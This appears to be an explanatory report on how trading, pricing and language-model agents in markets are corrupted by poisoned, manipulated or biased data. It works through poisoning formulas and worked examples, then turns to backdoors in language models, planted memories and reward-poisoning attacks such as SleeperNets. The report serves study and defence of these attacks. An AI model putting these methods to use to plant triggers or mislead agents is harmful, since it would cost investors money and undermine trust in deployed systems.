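# Learning agents in markets trained on biased or adversarial data

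## How market agents learn and where bad data enters

A learning agent is software that chooses market actions, such as trades, prices, bids or purchases, using rules it has learned from data. Funds, retailers and advertisers have used such software for years, and ordinary brokerage customers began using it in 2026. Most of the data comes from other people in the same market, through their orders, purchases, press releases and product reviews. Some of those people gain when an agent learns the wrong thing. A good deal of bad data also reaches agents by accident.

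Bad data can affect a market agent in three ways. It can change the trained model, which alters every later decision. It can enter the agent's memory, a store of notes the agent consults later, without changing the model. Or it can lead to a single bad trade and change neither the model nor the memory. A firm can retrain a model or delete a note, but it can seldom reverse a completed trade.

### Four kinds of agent

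The simplest design is a forecaster with a trading rule attached. The forecaster takes in recent prices, trading volumes and sometimes company accounts, and estimates the chance that a share will rise tomorrow. Each training example pairs one day's figures with a label that records whether the share then rose or fell. Training adjusts the forecaster's internal numbers until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. A separate rule then turns the estimate into a trade, for example by buying when the chance of a rise exceeds 55 percent. Anyone who can push the estimate from 54 to 56 percent can therefore make the agent buy with its owner's money.

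A reinforcement learner works without labels. It tries actions, receives a reward (a number, in markets usually profit) and comes to choose the actions that paid. Suppose a fund gives one 100,000 shares to sell before the close. For each situation the agent keeps an estimate of what selling quickly or slowly earns, and after each attempt it moves that estimate part of the way towards the result. In the simplest version:

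new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, a single reward that is $1,000 too high raises the estimate by $100, and about a tenth of that excess remains after 22 more trials with accurate rewards. A false loss can distort the estimate for much longer, because it may push the estimate so low that the agent stops choosing the action and gets no accurate results to correct it. This is partly why designers make these agents occasionally try actions that look unpromising.

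Pricing algorithms learn from sales. Suppose a shop pays $30 for each pair of headphones and sells 100 pairs at $50 one week, then 90 pairs at $60 the next. Profit rises from $2,000 to $2,700, so the algorithm settles on the higher price. The algorithm records what customers buy, but not their reasons. If 30 of the second week's buyers had held back in the hope of a discount, that week's profit would have been $1,800 and the algorithm would have gone back to $50. Bidding algorithms in advertising auctions learn in much the same way, from clicks and sales at different bids.

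A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, which reads text and market figures and can place orders or purchases. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 academic designs, which tend to imitate a trading firm, with analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents handing work to one another. Consumer versions are simpler. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, describes one agent that watches for new companies and analyst upgrades in a field such as semiconductors and adjusts a portfolio to match, and another that buys a five-star dog toy for no more than $30. Both agents act on opinions that other people published. The customer normally doesn't train the model, but gives instructions to one that an AI company has already trained on a vast body of text.

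Some agents combine these designs. Developers now tune language models directly on trading rewards, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, so a single agent can have the weaknesses of both a reinforcement learner and a model that reads news.

### Deployment in 2026

Firms say little about their forecasters and pricing algorithms, which they treat as trade secrets. Language-model agents are easier to count because brokers advertise them.

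On May 27, 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent to a separate account, at first for shares only, and give an agent a virtual credit card for shopping. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI programs to outside services. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. The crypto exchange Coinbase followed in June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). By early September, the German broker Scalable Capital had also opened its platform to AI assistants. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reported a warning from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, that trading agents can act beyond their authority.

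In late September, Robinhood put agents inside its own app for all of its roughly 29 million customers. By then, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, according to company figures in Roberts (2026), *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. That is about 200 transactions per account per day, so the count probably includes more than completed trades. The accounts still hold little money, just over $250 million on a platform that holds nearly $400 billion, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October 27 earnings call.

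Some brokers now let AI agents trade without a person approving each order. Robinhood customers approve each order by default but can turn that requirement off for an agent with its own account (PYMNTS, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026). In July, Interactive Brokers, a large global broker, still required clients to review every instruction an AI tool drafted and turn it into an order themselves (Interactive Brokers, 2026). By October 22, connected AI could submit orders there without approval of each trade (Bulusu, *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, 2026). The company's announcement covered more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds (Interactive Brokers, 2026).

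By contrast, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents that try to log in as a customer, and that Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits. Schwab's chief executive described 30 to 50 attempts a week by one agent, which is very few for a broker of that size. Schwab lets language models connect through a channel it controls, and some clients trade that way, but the models cannot move money out.

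### One record's path through an agent

Suppose a hypothetical company earned 40 cents a share last quarter, but a false record lists 60 cents. How much harm the record does depends on where it enters the system. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, divides a system's life into training and updating, live use, and operation with monitoring and feedback. A finer division makes it easier to see who can write to the agent's data at each point.

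Many parties contribute to the data at the collection stage. The company files its accounts, a data vendor copies them into a table, and news sites and forums repeat them. Any of these parties can introduce the 60 cents by accident, and a forger needs to fool only the least careful one. Even more people contribute to price histories, since everyone who trades adds to them. Correcting the source does not correct copies that others have already made.

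Only the developer runs the training, but everyone who contributed to the collected data influences the result. After training, the 60 cents usually remains only as a slight bias spread across many of the model's internal numbers. Correcting the table does not remove that bias until someone retrains the model on the corrected table, which a customer of an outside AI company cannot do.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Fewer people can change that set: the firm's staff, contractors who label examples, and companies that sell datasets. But each record has more influence, because one false figure among 5,000 examples is offset by far less accurate data than one among billions. The error remains for as long as the firm uses that version of the model.

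Markets change, so firms retrain their models, and each retraining gives anyone who trades or publishes another chance to influence what the models learn. How long an error lasts depends on the retraining method. A forecaster trained from scratch each night on the last 250 trading days will drop a false record about a year after absorbing it. If each update instead starts from the previous model and adds only new data, the error's effect fades, with no fixed end date. Models can also change without the user's involvement. Ren and colleagues point out that AI companies update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now running.

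Memory is unusual because the agent writes it itself, based on what it has read. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia on Day 1 and stores a belief that the company's prospects are good. Because of that belief, the agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. The firm begins a review only on Day 9, after a loss. The model never changed. The headline could have disappeared by Day 2, and a reviewer who checked only the news that arrived on Day 5 would find nothing wrong with it. Such a belief lasts until someone deletes it or the system is designed to let it expire.

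Finally, live input is open to anyone who can get text into a news feed, a review onto a product page, or an order into the order book, which is the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. False input affects only one decision unless the agent stores it, but that decision can commit the whole account.

### Poisoning, manipulation, bias and shift

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding to the data an agent learns from in order to change its later behaviour. Input manipulation means misleading a trained agent through what it reads when it makes a decision, without changing the model. The false earnings figure can be used for either, with quite different results.

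Suppose analysts expected a company to earn 50 cents a share, but it earned 40 and its share price fell. If someone poisons the training data by changing the 40 to 60, the example pairs better-than-expected earnings with a falling price. Enough such examples will teach a forecaster that prices fall after good earnings, and it will then sell other companies' shares on accurate good news.

Now suppose the training table is clean, and the forecaster has learned correctly that good surprises tend to come before rises. On the morning of the announcement, a false report of 60 cents reaches its feed. The forecaster buys on what is actually bad news and loses money when the real figure comes out. This is input manipulation. The model itself hasn't changed, so it will decide sensibly next quarter if it is given a true figure. The same falsehood in the first agent's training data made that agent sell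 on good news. A false report can also do both kinds of damage, if the firm archives that morning's feed and later trains on it. Planted memories fall somewhere between the two, because they change an agent's later behaviour without changing the model.

Neither term fits data that is unintentionally wrong or lopsided, which is simply biased. For example, a price history that leaves out bankrupt companies makes buying after a crash look safer than it was. Language models add their own form of bias, because a model tested on past years may have been trained on text describing what happened in them. Ren and colleagues cite a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents (return relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62 percent when the agents were tested on periods after the models' training data ended. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading content about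 a company, product or market, can be either bias or an attack, depending on whether someone intended to mislead.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an agent learned from and the data it now receives. For example, a forecaster trained in years of low interest rates can stop working when rates are high, even though every record from both periods is accurate. To the owner, a losing month looks much the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, the owner needs records of the agent's training data and its later inputs.

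### What an attacker can change, know and want

The attacker's capability comes first because it limits everything else. Zeng and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter labels (turning "rose" into "fell"), attacks that alter an example's figures, and attacks that add invented examples. They treat changes to live input separately. Each type of attack has constraints or risks. A doctored balance sheet still has to add up, and a trader who places an order intending to cancel it can lose money if somebody fills it first.

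An attacker's knowledge of an agent can range from a full copy of its model to only what the agent buys. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can build a stand-in model, find inputs that mislead it, and use them on the real target. This works because models trained on similar tasks often make similar mistakes. Zeng and colleagues list such transfer attacks against proprietary trading agents. Retail agents are hardly secret. The Robinhood demonstration that Roberts describes offered a choice of three models, and Wang and Saxena observe that builders copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds.

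Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to do general damage, such as making a rival's forecasts worse overall. Others want an agent to take a specific action, such as buying a particular share at a particular time. A third aim is a lasting advantage for one party, such as a slight bias towards one seller in every product comparison. General damage shows up in an agent's average results, but a specific action or a slight bias may barely change them. A backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is in the input, can have no effect on them until the signal arrives. A firm that monitors only total profit is therefore guarding mainly against general damage.

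### What makes markets unusual

An attacker can alter the data that market agents learn from just by taking part in the market, whereas in many other uses of machine learning the attacker must break into a system. Zeng and colleagues stress that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels. An agent may learn from any order, purchase or product review. Labels are also vulnerable, because whether a price "rose" depends on what other people did that day.

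Other traders can also profit from an agent's errors. If an agent pays $52 for a share worth $50, the seller gains $2, which gives someone a reason to look for the next such error. Attackers have to earn more than they spend, because moving a price takes money and other traders profit by pushing it back. Channels such as text and reviews are worrying because they cost less to manipulate.

The signal in market data is weak, so even a little tampering matters. A rule that predicts a share's direction correctly on 52 days in 100 has a two-point advantage over a coin toss. Over n days, the standard deviation of its hit rate is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 2,500 days, or roughly ten years of trading, for the advantage to equal two standard deviations. Someone who flips the labels on one record in fifty, picking records that support the rule, erases the advantage from the data completely. The same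 tampering would lower a photo classifier's measured accuracy from 99 percent to 97, and the classifier would still be useful. Chance variation this large also helps hide the tampering, since trading rules commonly stop working for a few months anyway.

Finally, an agent's own actions change the data it will learn from later. When a signal prompts an agent to make a large purchase, the purchase raises the price. The price record then shows a rise after the signal, and the agent treats that rise as evidence for its trading rule when it is next retrained. Wang and Saxena describe a market in which one agent's output immediately becomes another's input, so the agent that learns from the rise may not be the one that caused it.

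## How altered price records change a forecast or a trading rule

Suppose a firm trains a forecaster once, on a fixed file of past prices, and somebody alters the file beforehand. Training then works exactly as it should and finds the rule that best fits the file. The attacker's job is to choose false records that make a harmful rule the best fit. Researchers write this as a problem with two levels, because the attacker's optimisation contains the victim's:

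choose P from Φ to maximise A(w*),
where w* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

D is the clean training data, P is the attacker's set of false records, and D ∪ P is the combined file. w is the model's set of internal numbers. L is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the combined file, and w* is the set of numbers with the lowest loss, which is the trained model. Φ is the attacker's budget, meaning every set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, for example two added records with no price move above 5 percent. A is the attacker's objective, a score that is higher when the trained model suits the attacker better.

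*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version in which A is the model's error on clean data held back from training. That suits researchers, but a trader earns nothing from a rival's forecasting error itself, and would more likely set A to the profit from trading against the model or to the reliability of a backdoor. The formula also covers attackers who change existing records instead of adding new ones. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, an attacker shifts the outcomes of real records by a limited total amount.

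The problem is hard because the attacker has to predict how each false record will affect training. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) notes that one standard method requires solving a system of equations, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of model parameters. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the computation by eight, which rules the method out for deep networks. Attackers of large models therefore approximate by training a copy of the model part of the way, estimating which small change to a false record would raise A, making that change and repeating.

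### Two false records among a hundred true ones

A rule with a single number needs no approximation. It predicts tomorrow's return as b times today's return. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the b that makes the sum of squared forecast errors as small as possible. If the fitted line has to pass through the origin, so that a flat day predicts a flat day, the answer is:

b = sum of (today's return × tomorrow's return) / sum of (today's return)²

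Suppose the file holds 100 records, each pairing one day's return with the next day's, and every return is plus or minus 1 percent. In percentage points, each squared return is 1, so the squares sum to 100. The price moved the same way on both days in 55 records, and each of these adds 1 to the sum of products, while each of the other 45 subtracts 1. The products therefore sum to 10, and b is 10/100, or 0.10. After a 1 percent rise, the rule predicts a further rise of 0.1 percent, so the firm follows the trend.

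The attacker adds two false records, each with a day of +5 percent followed by a day of −5 percent. Each record adds 25 to the sum of squares and subtracts 25 from the sum of products. The sums become 150 and −40, and b becomes −0.27. After the same 1 percent rise, the rule now predicts a fall, and the firm bets against the trend. On the 100 true records, the clean rule gets the direction right 55 times and the poisoned rule 45 times.

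Extreme records have this much leverage because b is a weighted average. Each record has its own slope, tomorrow's return divided by today's, and its weight is the square of today's return. A true record has a weight of 1, while a false one has a slope of −1 and a weight of 25, so the two false records have a third of the total weight despite being 2 percent of the file. These weights arise because least squares minimizes squared errors. Under the clean rule, each false record has a forecast error of 5.5 points, and the square of that is about 30 times the average for a true record. Fitting to all the records reduces these two large errors but makes the forecasts on a hundred true records slightly worse.

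| Change to the 100 clean records | Sum of squares | Sum of products | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Add 2 records of +5% then −5% | 150 | −40 | −0.27 |
| Add 50 records of +1% then −1% | 150 | −40 | −0.27 |
| Add 2 records of +3% then −3% | 118 | −8 | −0.07 |
| Shift all 100 outcomes by 0.2 points against the previous day's move | 100 | −10 | −0.10 |

An honest mistake can do the same thing. If a clerk records one closing price 5 percent too high, the file shows a false rise that day and a false fall of about the same size the next, when the price returns to normal. Two such typing errors in a continuous price history would put b at around −0.2. (The damage is a little smaller than in the example because the false fall also counts as "today" in the following record, which adds to the sum of squares.)

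### Making false records hard to spot

A 5 percent price move is easy to detect among moves of 1 percent. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, and it used health, loan and house-price data. One of its attacks also produces extreme values. The attack generates records that resemble the clean data, moves their inputs to the edge of the permitted range, and sets each outcome to the opposite extreme from what the model predicts. This requires little knowledge of the training process, but a filter that rejects extreme values can catch it.

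A size limit alone doesn't solve the problem. If the firm in the example deletes every record with a move above 3 percent, two false records at exactly 3 percent still turn b negative. The attack in the last row of the table is worse for the firm. The attacker adds no records and shifts every outcome by 0.2 points, so no outcome is larger than 1.2 percent and b still ends up at −0.10. However, this attack requires altering all 100 records.

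Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, build this trade-off into the attacker's objective:

A = α × (error on clean data) − (1 − α) × R

R is the risk of detection, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the attacker's tolerance for that risk. R is lowest when the false records are roughly one typical error above or below the clean model's predictions, where they still shift the fit but could pass for noise. When α is 1, the attack produces extreme records like those in the example. As α falls, the false records move into the range of the genuine ones.

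The tests used interest rates on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, along with data on heart disease, house prices and household energy use. The stealthier attacks did less damage per record, but when the attack prioritized stealth, most of the standard filters and robust fitting methods made the model less accurate than it was with no protection. In a made-up example, one of these methods discarded several genuine records and none of the false ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split each dataset at random to keep natural change over time out of the results. A market forecaster can't avoid such change, because it trains on the past and trades in the future, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

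### Flipped labels in a share-price model

Label flipping reverses the recorded outcomes, so that "buy" becomes "sell", but leaves the input prices unchanged. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) tests it on a model that forecasts Google's share price.

The model was a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along a series of numbers. Each detector covered three neighbouring days. The network took 30 days of price changes as input and output "buy" or "sell" as a forecast of where the price would be 14 days later. The data were daily prices from 2006 to 2018, with the years up to 2014 used for training and the rest for testing.

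Gallagher and colleagues first trained the network on clean data. They then simulated trading over the training period and ranked the 30-day windows by profit. About a tenth of the windows were far worse than the others. The researchers reversed the labels on that tenth and trained a new network on the full set. The new network learned to treat the most costly trades as good ones.

In the trading simulation, the clean network earned $2,748 and the poisoned one lost $915. Cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows when a model is confident and wrong, rose from 2.65 to 5.8. Accuracy fell only slightly, so a firm that tracked only accuracy would have noticed very little. Profit could still fall sharply because accuracy counts every decision equally, while profit depends on the big moves, and the attack targeted the windows with the most money at stake.

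Zeng and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that flipping 10 percent of the labels "increases losses by more than 130%", but the paper's figures don't support that wording. The network trained on clean labels made money, so it had no trading losses to increase. Flipping the labels reduced profit by $3,663, or 133 percent of the original profit, which is probably the source of the number. Cross-entropy loss, the other possible meaning of "losses", rose by 119 percent.

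Even the corrected figure has little evidence behind it, because Gallagher and colleagues tested only one share and compared one clean network with one poisoned network. In their other experiments, the clean network had a cross-entropy loss of 4.95 instead of 2.65, a difference they attribute to retraining from new random starting values. If retraining alone can move the loss by 2.3, some of the 3.15-point rise after poisoning could be due to chance, and so could some of the lost profit. Repeating the training a few dozen times with different starting values would have shown how much.

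The paper also has no comparison with labels flipped at random, so we can't tell how much the ranking by profit added. Random flipping can be harmful in other settings. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment by Kure and colleagues on insurance claims, in which randomly changing 5 percent of the labels cut the share of frauds detected from 88 to 47 percent.

### Editing the prices that a known model reads

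Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied an attacker who wants a particular forecast. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few values. To look further ahead it feeds its own forecasts back in as if they were data. With d past values and weights θ₁ to θ_d, the model is:

x_t = θ₁x_{t−1} + θ₂x_{t−2} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}

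The attacker edits the last d values by amounts δ. In the main version of the problem, the attacker solves:

choose δ to minimise the sum over days k of v_k × (f_k(δ) − g_k)², with δ inside the budget β

Here f_k(δ) is the forecast for day k after the edits δ, g_k is the attacker's target for that forecast, and v_k is how much the attacker cares about that day. The forecasts change in direct proportion to the edits, so standard software can find the best δ exactly.

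Alfeld and colleagues illustrate the recursion with a model that forecasts each day's value from the previous two days, with weights of 0.5 on the more recent day and −0.6 on the earlier one. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast for Wednesday is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. Thursday's forecast uses that 0.4 and comes to −1, and Friday's comes to −0.74. Raising Tuesday's value by 0.1 raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.05. It lowers Thursday's by 0.035, because Tuesday's value now has a negative weight, and Friday's by 0.0475. In this model, the recursion passes small edits on without amplifying them, and their effect eventually dies away, although Zeng and colleagues describe the recursion as amplifying them.

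The recursion also limits the attacker, who can edit two values and so can freely set only two of the three forecasts, with the model determining the third. If the forecasts are 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, the forecast for Friday must be 4.4. An attacker who also wants 10 on Friday must accept the nearest path the model can produce.

Alfeld and colleagues fitted a model to American natural-gas prices from 2014 and used the previous five days' prices to forecast the next ten days. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only raise past prices, by no more than 0.1 in total across the five days. The first attacker came very close to producing both spikes. The second produced the later dip but mostly missed the earlier one, because raising a past price lowers the forecast only where the model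 gives that price a negative effect. Zeng and colleagues report the limit on changes as "10%", but it is 0.1 in price units.

Despite its title, the paper describes input manipulation. The attack never changes the weights θ, so the problem has no inner level at which a victim trains a model. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless list the study under training-data poisoning.

The attacker needs to know the model, but may be able to work out a simple one from its published forecasts. In the example, anyone who sees the three forecasts, and knows Tuesday's value and that the model looks back two days, can write two equations and solve them for the two weights. The stronger assumption is that the attacker sees every past value before choosing the edits. That fits someone who misreports old figures, but an attacker who has to commit to each day's edit before seeing the next day's value would do worse.

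Later work extended this kind of attack to neural networks. Gallagher and colleagues moved each of the 30 inputs to their trained network by up to the share's average daily change, and cross-entropy loss rose from 4.95 to 18.72. Changing a single input by about twice as much had roughly half the effect on simulated profit. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked a larger network, trained on 360 American shares, that forecasts the next 20 days of prices from the previous 100. An attack designed to tilt the forecast line could double its slope. A separate network meant to distinguish real price series from altered ones was right only 57 percent of the time. Luszczynski argues that a steeper trend is more useful to an attacker than a large error in no particular direction, because a buyer acts on the trend. Both studies gave the attacker full access to the model.

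### Who could alter the records

An exchange's trade history is a poor target for tampering because vendors, brokers and regulators all hold copies that a false price would not match. A trader can instead move the real price, which creates a true record of an artificial move, but this is expensive.

Copies of price records are easier to reach than the originals. An employee or intruder at a data vendor could change the history that customers download, and a customer with only one vendor would have nothing to compare it with. Labels are even more exposed because firms usually calculate them in-house and store them in a separate file. Flipping 10 percent of the training labels in the Google experiment would require changing only about 200 entries, but anyone who recalculated the labels from the prices would find every change. Zeng and colleagues judge that altering labels or figures requires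 more access to a firm's data than inserting new records.

Outsiders can most easily alter a forecast through alternative data, which are figures such as website visits, fuel stocks and electricity use that investors buy to anticipate prices. Alfeld and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who uses a network of hijacked computers to create false visits to a website, and a paper mill that turns on heaters to make demand for electricity look higher. Neither has to break into the forecaster's systems. The forecaster may also have no second record to check against, since the website did receive the visits and the mill did use the power.

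The Google prices in the label-flipping experiment came from Kaggle, where anyone can upload data for others to use. Zhao and colleagues list open datasets and outside vendors among the usual entry points for poisoned data. Someone building a trading agent at home might well rely on a stranger's price file, though a large fund is unlikely to.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a trading model that went wrong because someone falsified its training data. That is weak evidence of safety, since a fund has good reason to keep such a case quiet and may never discover it. Still, all the financial results above come from simulations or from forecasts that nobody traded on.

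In the closest public case, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged an insider, Jian Wu, in September 2025. Wu, a former model developer at the New York quantitative fund Two Sigma, was accused of secretly manipulating at least 14 of its investment models between 2021 and 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu presented the models as sources of new forecasts but changed them so that they effectively copied the firm's other models. The SEC alleges that the resulting trades cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York brought criminal charges the same day and described Wu as a fugitive (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Wu had denied responsibility for the losses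 in an earlier court filing and blamed "abysmally weak controls" at the firm, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

If the allegations are true, Wu changed the models' parameters directly, altering w in the notation above but not D. Prosecutors also allege that he secretly tested models on datasets that misrepresented how they would perform in use, which would have corrupted the firm's judgement of the models rather than their training. ThinkAdvisor also reports the SEC's finding that many Two Sigma employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters, and that the firm took four years to address the problem after staff raised it. An insider with such access has little reason to poison training data. Poisoning makes more sense for people who can reach the data but not the model, such as a vendor's employee, the publisher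 of a shared dataset, or a company whose own activity ends up in the figures.

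## Planted documents, hidden triggers and false memories in language models

A language model learns from text that almost anyone can publish. Developers first pretrain it on a vast collection of web pages, books and code, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example questions and answers. False text in either stage can have a lasting effect on the weights, the model's internal numbers. An agent can also keep false text outside the weights, in a memory or a collection of documents that it searches while it works. A broker's customer who runs an agent on another company's model can inspect only the memory and the documents.

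### How a model learns a hidden trigger

The two false price records in the previous section made the firm's trading rule worse on ordinary days, so a test on clean data would have exposed them. A backdoor avoids this by tying the false lesson to a signal that clean data never contains. Suppose the same rule has a second input, z, which is 1 when some rare signal is present and 0 otherwise:

forecast = b × today's return + c × z

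In all 100 clean records z is 0, so those records have no influence on c. The attacker adds one record in which the signal is present, the price is flat, and a 5 percent fall follows. Least squares fits that record exactly by setting c to −5, and b stays at 0.10. Adding a million more clean records would not change c. The poisoned rule makes exactly the same forecasts as the clean one until the signal appears, when it predicts a crash and the firm sells.

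Language models learn triggers in a similar but messier way. After each batch of text, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. If a rare string comes before the same kind of text in many documents, these adjustments build a link between the two. Ordinary documents don't contain the string, so they do little to weaken the link. But the model uses the same weights for everything it learns, so one document is rarely enough to form the link, and later training on clean text can gradually erase it.

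Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure how the model behaves without the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including it.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the data an attacker controls, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens, which few attackers could manage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attack's success depends on this share.

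The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Larger models received more clean text, at the usual rate of about 20 tokens per parameter (model weight).

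| Model parameters | Training tokens, roughly | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

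A second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data, and it still refused harmful requests containing a string that only resembled the trigger. The fine-tuning result is probably the more worrying one for a firm that pays contractors to label financial news, because one contractor could easily supply a few hundred examples.

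The 250-document pretraining result has narrow implications for markets. The planted behaviour was gibberish, which would make a trading agent fail but not make it buy anything in particular. Commercial developers also train pretrained models much further before selling them, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. It leaves open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a specific situation, needs more documents. The largest model tested was small by commercial standards.

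### From gibberish to a preferred stock

Unlike a gibberish trigger, a planted preference for a stock has to appear when a customer mentions the company by name, and the clean data may be full of that name. The planted text then competes with honest text about the company, much as the false price records competed with the true ones, so the number of documents needed would probably grow with the amount of honest text. On this reasoning, Apple would be a hard target, while a company that listed last month, with a few dozen web pages about it, would be much easier. No public experiment appears to have planted a stock preference through pretraining and then let the model trade.

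In the closest result, cited by Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) poisoned the fine-tuning data of T5, an older and smaller language model. About 100 examples were enough to make it treat phrases of the attacker's choice as negative. If the phrase were a company's name, a model that scores news for a trading agent could mark down accurate reports about that company. The agent would then receive a steady flow of falsely negative scores.

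A firm might try to protect itself by searching the training text for the false claim. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that a model can learn something that appears nowhere in its training text. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and worked out the direction in which training on that pair would push an existing model's weights. They then searched for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximising:

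cos(push from the planted text, push from the secret pair)

The cosine is 1 when both pushes point the same way. The researchers scattered the resulting texts through the training data and trained new models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The new models learned the secret even though less than 0.005 percent of the tokens were poisoned, and the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was below one in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

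The method was designed to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, so the test was lenient. A response token counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely choices, even if the model would usually have written something else. Whoever plants the text also has to know the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The result is mainly a warning about keyword filters, because learning random tokens is very different from learning an opinion about a share.

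Getting text into the training data is less of an obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 percent of a typical open pretraining dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that affected the 13-billion-parameter model.

A stock promoter could also publish many web pages in the hope that developers will collect them for training. If a chatbot later repeated the promoter's claims, that alone would not show that it had learned them in training, because it might have found the pages in a live web search.

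### Altered rewards in reinforcement learners

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a reinforcement learner that trades on prices through its rewards, even though the learner reads no documents. TrojDRL, a 2019 attack, did this to agents learning to play Atari video games. At a small number of training steps, the attacker added a trigger to what the agent observed and replaced the reward with +1 if the agent took the action the attacker wanted, and with −1 otherwise. The agent's estimates moved towards these false rewards as they would towards real ones.

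*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that a fixed false reward doesn't always work. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to sell when it sees the trigger, and so gives it a false reward of 1 for selling and −1 for holding. If the agent expects to earn 10 later by holding and only 2 by selling, holding is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and selling is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so the agent holds.

SleeperNets waits until a run of training is over, estimates the later profits from the record, and subtracts them from the false reward. Leaving aside the discount that agents usually apply to later rewards, the rule is:

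altered reward = c − later profits, if the agent took the target action
altered reward = −c − later profits, if it took any other action

With c at 1, selling is now worth 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 and holding is worth −1 − 10 + 10 = −1, so the agent learns to sell regardless of what the market was about to do. The attack also adjusts the reward one step earlier so that the tampering doesn't change how the agent values ordinary situations.

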